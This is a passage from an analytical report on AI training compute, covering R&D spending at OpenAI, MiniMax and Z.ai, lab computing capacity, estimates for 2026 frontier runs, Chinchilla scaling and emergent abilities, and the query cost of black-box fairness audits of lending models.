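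|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |

The first tenfold increase costs the developer almost nothing. The third multiplies the whole budget by more than five in four months, when the largest training runs have been growing that much in a year. If the total budget grows 5× a year and post-training grows a thousandfold, post-training would take up the entire budget after

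ln 101 / ln (1,000 / 5) = 0.87 years

or about ten and a half months. After that, post-training can grow no faster than the budget. Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion in September 2025, when it wrote that the current rates could not continue for much more than a year. Building enough tasks for the models to practise on may be a tighter limit than the number of chips.

Post-training also loses its price advantage once a developer spends as much on it as on pre-training. Tripling either then costs the same, so a larger pre-training run becomes attractive again. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument when he wrote that pre-training was not dead but waiting for reasoning to catch up. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long", and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

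### What developers spend outside the final run

GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop. Based on reported projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. R&D compute includes final runs, experiments of every size, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never releases. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has described experiments as essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run.

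Companies rarely say how they divide their compute spending. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish what they spent on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

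They used training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models, the study assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a lower range for reinforcement learning, given as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. It then drew 50,000 random combinations of these values to measure how much the result varied.

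The cost depends heavily on utilization. At $2 an hour, 1e24 FLOP costs $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $11.2 million at 5%.

Developers pay for much of a model's compute months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, for instance, went with its releases in calendar 2025. The results were:

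| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Final runs' share of FLOP if they use chips twice as efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |

The last column is an illustration of a caveat in the study, which measures spending and not FLOP. In a final run, engineers try to keep every chip busy. In research, chips often sit idle between experiments or while somebody looks for a bug, and the company pays for them anyway. A dollar spent on research may therefore buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If s is the final runs' share of spending and they get r times as many operations per dollar as other R&D work, their share of FLOP is

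r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

The last column assumes r = 2, which is a guess. The ratio could be close to 1, or even lower, for a final run that is mostly reinforcement learning. Final runs would still account for less than half of the operations at all three companies unless r were above 3.4.

The shares are uncertain for other reasons too. OpenAI's $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training models and $2 billion for research hardware. Epoch AI got the $2 billion by doubling a cost of $1 billion a year, on the assumption that OpenAI spreads the cost of the hardware over two years. If OpenAI spreads it over four years, the total rises to $7 billion and the final runs' share falls to about 7%. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only computing that it buys from other companies, so its true R&D total is probably higher and the final runs' share lower.

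MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is particularly hard to estimate. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments that led to them.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but their shares make it unlikely that OpenAI's low share in 2024 was peculiar to that company or year.

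When the final training run uses a small share of a developer's computing, the developer can enlarge that run by cutting back on experiments, or shrink it to do more experiments, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025. A final run took only about a tenth of R&D spending, so its size is a poor guide to whether a company's total computing is growing or shrinking.

### How much computing the companies use

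Company totals avoid this problem because they include everything, although they also include the chips that answer users' questions. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its capacity over several years, in the form of electrical power. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
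| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's power use roughly tripled each year for two years. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, helped by more efficient chips, and grew about 17-fold in total.

To make the conversion, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling that year (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It then divided the added power by the power each type of chip needs in a server. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably exclude cooling and other equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they include it. The 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

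Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of each year by the price of renting an H100 gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s for the end of 2025, very close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about 30% more than the power-based estimate, although the intervals overlap. If the higher 2024 figure is right, capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025 instead of 4.5-fold.

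The estimates for the other laboratories at the end of 2025 are less certain:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

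For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is deciding how much of the parent company's hardware the AI laboratory uses. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, not a neutral source, and Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller total. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025 if that estimate and the memo's figure are both right.

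Only part of this capacity goes to research and training. OpenAI split its computing roughly equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, so its R&D computing grew more slowly than its total.

A final training run can be small beside these totals. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that capacity would perform roughly 1.1e28 FLOP in a year. If half of that, 5.6e27 FLOP, went to R&D, a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5e26 FLOP, would have used roughly 9% of OpenAI's R&D computing for the year. GPT-5 probably used less.

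More recent figures are for spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This fits Epoch AI's figure of 4× annual growth for Anthropic's spending, versus 3× for OpenAI's. If each dollar bought more computing each year, the companies' capacity grew faster than their spending, though the rise in rental prices in 2026 would have reduced the difference.

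These rates are similar to the long-run growth of the largest training runs, but they can't confirm that the runs have kept growing, because both companies were also adding customers quickly.

### The largest runs of 2026

Developers disclosed even less about final runs in 2026 than about their total computing. The usual starting point is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5e26 FLOP to train. Even in 2025, estimates for xAI differed. Some suggested it might have completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, which Transformer called dubious, and others put the figure closer to 1e26.

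Outside estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 are near 1e27 FLOP. They begin with the computing power that a leading company could have set aside for one run in late 2025. About 300 megawatts of chips would supply some 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and three months at 40% utilization gives

4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = 1.2e27 FLOP

This calculation estimates what Anthropic could have done. The power, run length and number format are all assumptions, so the result is much weaker evidence than an estimate from a known cluster or a published dataset.

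When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, a rack holding 72 GPUs. OpenAI's statement refers to individual GPUs, but Soha took Huang to mean 100,000 complete racks. That can't be right, because each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need 14 gigawatts, and the largest AI data centers in 2026 had about one.

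Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that training lasted 90 to 120 days. It also reports a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That cost is the number of GPUs multiplied by the reported duration and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, so it can't be used to verify the other figures.

With the length of the run, it is possible to calculate a range for training compute. One GPU of this generation has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. For 100,000 of them:

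- Low: 16-bit numbers, 30% utilization and 90 days give 5.8e26 FLOP.
- High: 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization and 120 days give 2.6e27 FLOP.

The true figure could be lower than this range if much of the run was reinforcement learning. At 10% utilization, the low case would give 1.9e26 FLOP. The true figure could also be higher than the range, since OpenAI said "more than" 100,000.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What is disclosed and what is estimated |
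|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Probably somewhat below Grok 4 | Estimated, from likely cost |
| GPT-5 | Below GPT-4.5 | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | Estimated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1e27 | Estimated, from assumed hardware |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 6e26 to 2.6e27 | Number of GPUs disclosed; length of run reported without a source; total estimated |

Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 has therefore probably come true. The whole calculated range for Astra is above Grok 4's training compute, which Epoch AI thought was slightly more than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures also fit a return to larger pre-training runs, with clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards and a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

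You's prediction is harder to judge. In 2025 he expected no pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. If the estimates for Mythos 5 are right, one happened at least a year earlier. But those estimates rest on assumed hardware, and Astra's range includes values both below and above 1e27. That range also covers all of Astra's training, while You's prediction was only about pre-training.

Astra came out about 14 months after Grok 4. If it was the largest run by then, its compute range implies growth of between 1.2× and 4.2× a year. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a run of 3.2e27 FLOP, above the top of the range. This is some evidence that the largest runs have fallen behind the trend since Grok 4, but a larger undisclosed run by a competitor would raise the growth estimate.

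Huang also wrote that another 400,000 GPUs would soon come online. Infobae presents this in its headline as what OpenAI's next model will need, but 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, notes that Huang did not say what the chips were for or when they would start running. The chips could just as well serve users or run experiments.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

A jump in capabilities can suggest a much larger training run. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the possibility that one striking result came from an unusually large increase in training compute that a developer could not sustain.

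METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data, including training compute and the scores of unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote that it was "confident" that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause.

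Anthropic's training compute may still have been growing and contributing to progress. If it grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it could explain the old rate of progress but not the increase. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with considerable uncertainty, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, also quotes the judgment that a shortage of training compute was unlikely to hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months.

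Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about compute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not publish the figures. Because METR saw the redacted material, its conclusion is still better evidence than a guess from public benchmark scores.

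If METR is right about the cause, part of Anthropic's progress now comes from computing that doesn't appear in training-compute figures. When an AI agent writes code or runs an experiment for Anthropic's researchers, that inference counts towards R&D compute but not towards the final training run of the model it helps develop.

Public databases of released models also omit some training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. METR needed their scores to see the full acceleration.

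## Does more training compute make a model more complex?

The argument that growing compute makes audits harder starts from the assumption that a model trained with more compute is more complex. People use "complex" for at least four different things:

- the number of parameters
- capacity, or how well models of a given design can fit arbitrary labels
- the range of things a trained model can do
- the engineering of the training process and of the software around the model

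Training compute and model size can change independently. Meta's Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Training compute rose more than sevenfold, and the newer model could do more.

### Splitting compute between parameters and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under its recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, although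 MT-NLG was three times the size of GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They described a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. If compute C is fixed at 6ND, the loss is lowest when

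N is proportional to C^a, with a = β / (α + β)

When α and β are equal, a is one half, and parameters and data should both grow with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They thought the 2020 study went wrong partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. The schedule sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training. Using the same one throughout made short runs look worse than they should have, and so made extra data look less useful.

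To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The formula shows why. Using constants that Epoch AI later re-estimated,

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total loss |
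|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher had more parameters than it could make good use of with so little text.

The re-estimated constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph. They found that the fitting program in the third method had stopped too early, so its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. Their corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and a = 0.51, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original models' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed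 near 20 whichever counts they used.

The square-root rule is therefore fairly secure for models of this type. If compute grows 4× a year, parameters should grow √4 = 2.0× a year, and if it grows 5×, they should grow √5 = 2.2×. Using an exponent of 0.46 or 0.51 instead of one half only widens the range to between 1.9× and 2.3×. Under the square-root rule, parameters would grow by a factor of 32 to 56 over five years, far less than compute.

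### Smaller models and unused parameters

The Chinchilla rule minimizes training compute and doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because each answer then takes less compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls such models deliberately overtrained. Llama 3.1 405B is a mild case, with about 39 tokens per parameter, calculated from the 3.8e25 FLOP listed in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

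Mixture-of-experts designs depart from the rule in the other direction. Each token passes through only a few of the experts, so a developer can increase the number of parameters by adding experts without adding arithmetic. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in 2025 with Kimi K2, whose design resembles that of the earlier DeepSeek-V3. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, up from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, but uses 32.6 billion for each token, down from 37 billion. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes the experiments behind this choice, in which adding experts at a fixed amount of compute consistently lowered the loss.

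The table compares the sizes of some large models with the sizes that the Chinchilla rule would give for their training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters has training compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120). All the models except GPT-3 have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Size under the Chinchilla rule | Active parameters | Total parameters |
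|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | 51 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8e24 | 180 billion | 180 billion | 180 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 560 billion | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0e24 | 160 billion | 33 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7e24 | 280 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |

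The compute figures for Kimi K2 and V4-Pro cover only pre-training and are calculated from active parameters and training tokens. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek gives the parameter counts, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of technical notes, gives 33 trillion tokens. The counts for Kimi K3 are from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

Falcon-180B matches the rule almost exactly. GPT-3 is more than three times as large as the rule would give, and Llama 3.1 405B is somewhat smaller. The mixture-of-experts models have far fewer active parameters than the rule would give and far more in total. However, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the rule to models that use every parameter for every token, so a different ratio may suit mixture-of-experts models better.

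Total parameters no longer rise in proportion to training compute. V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took about a quarter as much compute to pre-train. From Falcon-180B to V4-Pro, compute rose 2.6-fold and total parameters ninefold, while active parameters fell by almost three quarters.

The growth rate of open-weight models depends on the starting point. From Google's mT5, one of the larger downloadable models of 2020 with 13 billion parameters, to Kimi K3, total parameters grew about 2.5× a year. But some of that growth was open models catching up with GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, which Rahman and colleagues identify as the first downloadable model above 1e23 FLOP, matched GPT-3's size in May 2022. From OPT-175B to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 1.9× a year. This is close to the 2.0× to 2.2× implied by the Chinchilla rule, but mostly by coincidence, since much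 of the growth came from adding experts that are idle for most tokens.

Kimi K3 is the largest of several very large open models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion parameters in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

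BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) reports a much lower growth rate from the consultancy Omdia, which found that frontier models' parameter counts had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the two years before. Omdia published this before Kimi K3 came out. The choice of 2021 as the starting point may also matter, because Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, already had about 1.7 trillion parameters that year. That is slightly more than V4-Pro has, and Google trained it with a small fraction of the compute used for V4-Pro.

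### Closed models since GPT-4

Leading companies stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4, so the sizes of their models since then are estimates. Parameter counts had grown roughly 10,000-fold in less than five years between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but after that models seemed at first to shrink. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

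Erdil inferred the sizes from price and speed. A smaller model is cheaper and faster to run, and OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, against $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o also ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second, while GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, reached at most about 55. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running GPT-4 on rented chips, and warned that the result for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Better software or thinner profit margins could explain some of the price difference, but probably not all of the ninefold difference in estimated size.

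He gave four reasons for the change. Demand from users made small models more valuable, and companies could improve them by overtraining or by distilling larger ones. The Chinchilla result had shown that earlier models were too large for their data. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so the cost of each token matters more. Synthetic data also let developers spend compute on better training text instead of a bigger model. All four allow compute to rise without adding parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had anticipated the change in April 2023, when he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had reached a dead end (The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*).

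Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. Current estimates suggest that the largest closed models are indeed bigger than GPT-4. For Claude Mythos 5, one outside estimate is about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active for each token. It starts from an assumed 1.3e27 FLOP of training compute, takes 120 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model, and assumes that one parameter in eight is active:

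N = √(1.3e27 / (6 × 120)) = 1.3 trillion active parameters

Multiplying by eight gives a little over 10 trillion total parameters. Anthropic has confirmed none of these inputs. The estimate also isn't evidence that parameters grow with compute, because its parameter count is calculated from compute.

A network's capacity depends more on its size and design than on how long it is trained. Capacity concerns whether any setting of the network's parameters could fit a set of arbitrary labels, and further training only selects one of those settings. Training the same network on more text therefore uses more compute without changing its capacity, while adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model may increase capacity with little extra compute.

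### Average loss and particular skills

A model can become harder to describe because it is larger or because more training has given it new abilities. These abilities are harder to predict than the model's average loss.

The loss is predictable partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, which involve spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and everything else in the text. A sudden improvement in predicting one kind of token barely changes the average. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, using 100 times Chinchilla's training compute (10 times the parameters and 10 times the data) would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) would rise from about 14% to about 15%. That small change could include large improvements in mathematics or programming, but the formula doesn't show which abilities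 would improve.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases in which skills seemed to appear abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, models in the GPT-3 family could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2e22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5e24 FLOP, scored above chance.

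Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens, gets each one right with probability p, and earns a point only if the whole answer is correct. If its errors are independent, its expected score is

p^10

As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but the score stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its improvement looked smooth. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where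 nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough score.

This is a good argument against sudden changes inside the model, at least for the re-scored tasks. It is less reassuring about prediction. Someone who relies on a model's arithmetic needs the whole answer to be right, and the share of fully correct answers still rises steeply. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know, before the larger model exists, which measure to use and how it relates to success at the task.

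Work from 2025 supports this more cautious reading. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found another source of apparent jumps by repeatedly training small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, models either learned the skill or failed to, with few results in between. Larger models succeeded in a gradually rising share of runs, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see what looked like a sudden breakthrough. This matters in practice because developers train their largest models only once, though the experiments used artificial tasks and much smaller models.

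Releases in 2026 show how much a model's behavior can change while its size stays the same. Moonshot AI kept the total and active parameter counts of Kimi K3 in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but added further reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and changed some of the attention layers. According to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a measure of how reliably the model runs computer commands, based on real users' sessions, rose from 4.5% below the average model to 7.9% above it.

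Kimi K3.1 Pro's skills are also uneven. It scored 65.7% on a general test of computer-terminal work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On a scientific version of the test, it scored only 38.1%, while Astra scored 68.1%. An outsider therefore can't tell from a model's size which skills it has.

### The engineering around the model

OpenAI produced the original GPT-3 in a single stage of pre-training, while Kimi K3 took many more stages. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, describes pre-training in which the length of text the model could handle grew in four steps, from 8,000 tokens to 1 million. Moonshot AI then trained the model on selected examples, used reinforcement learning to make nine specialized versions, and trained a single model to imitate them. The notes also list separate software for running the training environments, distributing the experts among chips, and storing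 intermediate results.

Some of this work results from scale. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes sending tokens to the right experts as one of the main difficulties of a model that uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If some experts receive too many tokens, the chips holding the others sit idle. The company developed a new method for balancing the load and recommends running the finished model on at least 64 connected chips.

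Much of the engineering behind a model exists to save compute. Moonshot AI says that changes to the design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, and Xinhua reports that the company managed this despite limited hardware. Engineering can therefore become more complicated when developers use more compute, as when a run needs many more chips to work together, and also when they try to get more out of the same compute.

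### How much complexity follows from compute

Parameter count is the only measure of complexity with a rule linking its growth to growth in compute. When compute grows four to five times a year, the rule gives roughly a doubling of parameters. But the rule is only a recommendation for one type of model, and developers don't always follow it. They have raised compute while keeping models the same size or shrinking them, and have added a trillion parameters while using less compute than earlier models needed. Growth in capacity should be no more predictable, because capacity depends on the same choices of size and design.

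The case is stronger for behavior, since models trained with more compute can usually do more, and some of their new skills are hard to foresee. But nobody has a unit for the range of a model's behavior, so nobody can say how fast it grows. Post-training can also widen that range considerably while using a small part of the compute. Engineering has become more elaborate over the same years, but there is no evidence that it does so in proportion to FLOP. Knowing a developer's training compute is therefore a poor substitute for finding out how large the model is, how it was built and what it can do.

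## Is a higher-capacity model harder to audit by querying it?

Capacity (the ability to fit arbitrary labels) is the sense of complexity with the clearest mathematical link to audit difficulty. The link applies to black-box audits, in which the auditor can query a model but can't inspect its parameters. Capacity matters when the auditor wants a guarantee that still holds after the company changes the model, but high capacity doesn't increase the number of queries needed to estimate how the model treats two groups today.

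### Estimates and guarantees

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a regulator auditing a lending company. The company's model reads an application and approves or rejects it. The regulator wants to know the gap in approval rates between two groups:

gap = share of group A approved − share of group B approved

The gap lies between −1 and 1, and a gap of 0 means the model approves both groups equally often. Researchers call this measure of fairness demographic parity.

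The regulator can estimate the gap by submitting randomly chosen applications from each group and comparing the approval rates. With about 770 applications per group, the estimate will be within 5 percentage points of the true gap about 95% of the time. Getting within 1 point takes 25 times as many applications. These numbers are the same for a linear model and a neural network with a trillion parameters, because the error depends on the sample size and the approval rates, not on how the model works. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) contrasts this with audits that first reconstruct the model, which need more queries when the model could be more complex.

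But the company can replace its model the day after the audit. Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator keeps a record of its queries and can repeat them, so the new model has to give the same answers to those queries but can answer any others differently. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate to within a chosen error for any such replacement model.

They also assume that the regulator knows the model class, meaning all the models that the company's chosen design could produce, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. If H is the class, h is the audited model and S is the set of queried applications, the models consistent with the audit are

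H(h, S) = all models h′ in H for which h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S

The spread of this set is the range of gaps that the company could switch to:

spread = largest gap in H(h, S) − smallest gap in H(h, S)

If the spread is 0.1, the regulator can report the midpoint and be off by at most 0.05, even after a switch to another model. If the spread is close to 2, the audit guarantees almost nothing about the next model.

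Knowing the model class helps when the class is simple. A linear model with two inputs draws a straight line through the applications and approves those on one side. A few well-placed queries near the line rule out most other lines, and so most other gaps. Yan and Zhang found the best deterministic strategy by treating the audit as a game. The auditor picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, and an imaginary opponent gives the least helpful answer consistent with some model in the class.

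They proved that, under standard assumptions, even approximating the number of queries this strategy needs is computationally intractable. Their practical alternative repeatedly trains new models from the class, which would take a great deal of compute for a large neural network.

### The random-sampling theorem

Godinot and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a class that can fit any labels. For every possible pattern of approvals and rejections, such a class contains a model that produces it. They proved that after any set of queries,

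spread = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

Querying 10% of both groups therefore leaves a spread of 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.

Suppose that each group has 1,000 possible applicants, the auditor queries 100 from each, and the model approves 50 of each 100. The company can switch to a model that keeps those 200 answers, approves the other 900 applicants in group A and rejects the other 900 in group B. The approval rates are then 95% and 5%, a gap of 0.9. Doing the reverse gives a gap of −0.9, which is 1.8 away. Different answers to the 200 queries could shift both extremes, but by the same amount, so the distance between them would still be 1.8.

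With a linear model, a rejection often implies that the model also rejects applicants who are worse off in every respect. If the model comes from a class that can fit any labels, an answer about one applicant reveals nothing about any other, because a model that rejects one applicant could still approve all the others. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so no strategy can beat random sampling. To bring the spread down to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

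The auditor still has to decide how to divide the queries between the groups, and the division can matter a lot. If group A has 100 possible applicants and group B has 900, using 100 queries to cover 10% of each group leaves a spread of 1.8, while using all 100 on group A leaves a spread of only 1. "Random sampling" in the theorem means choosing at random within each group after the auditor has decided how many queries each group gets.

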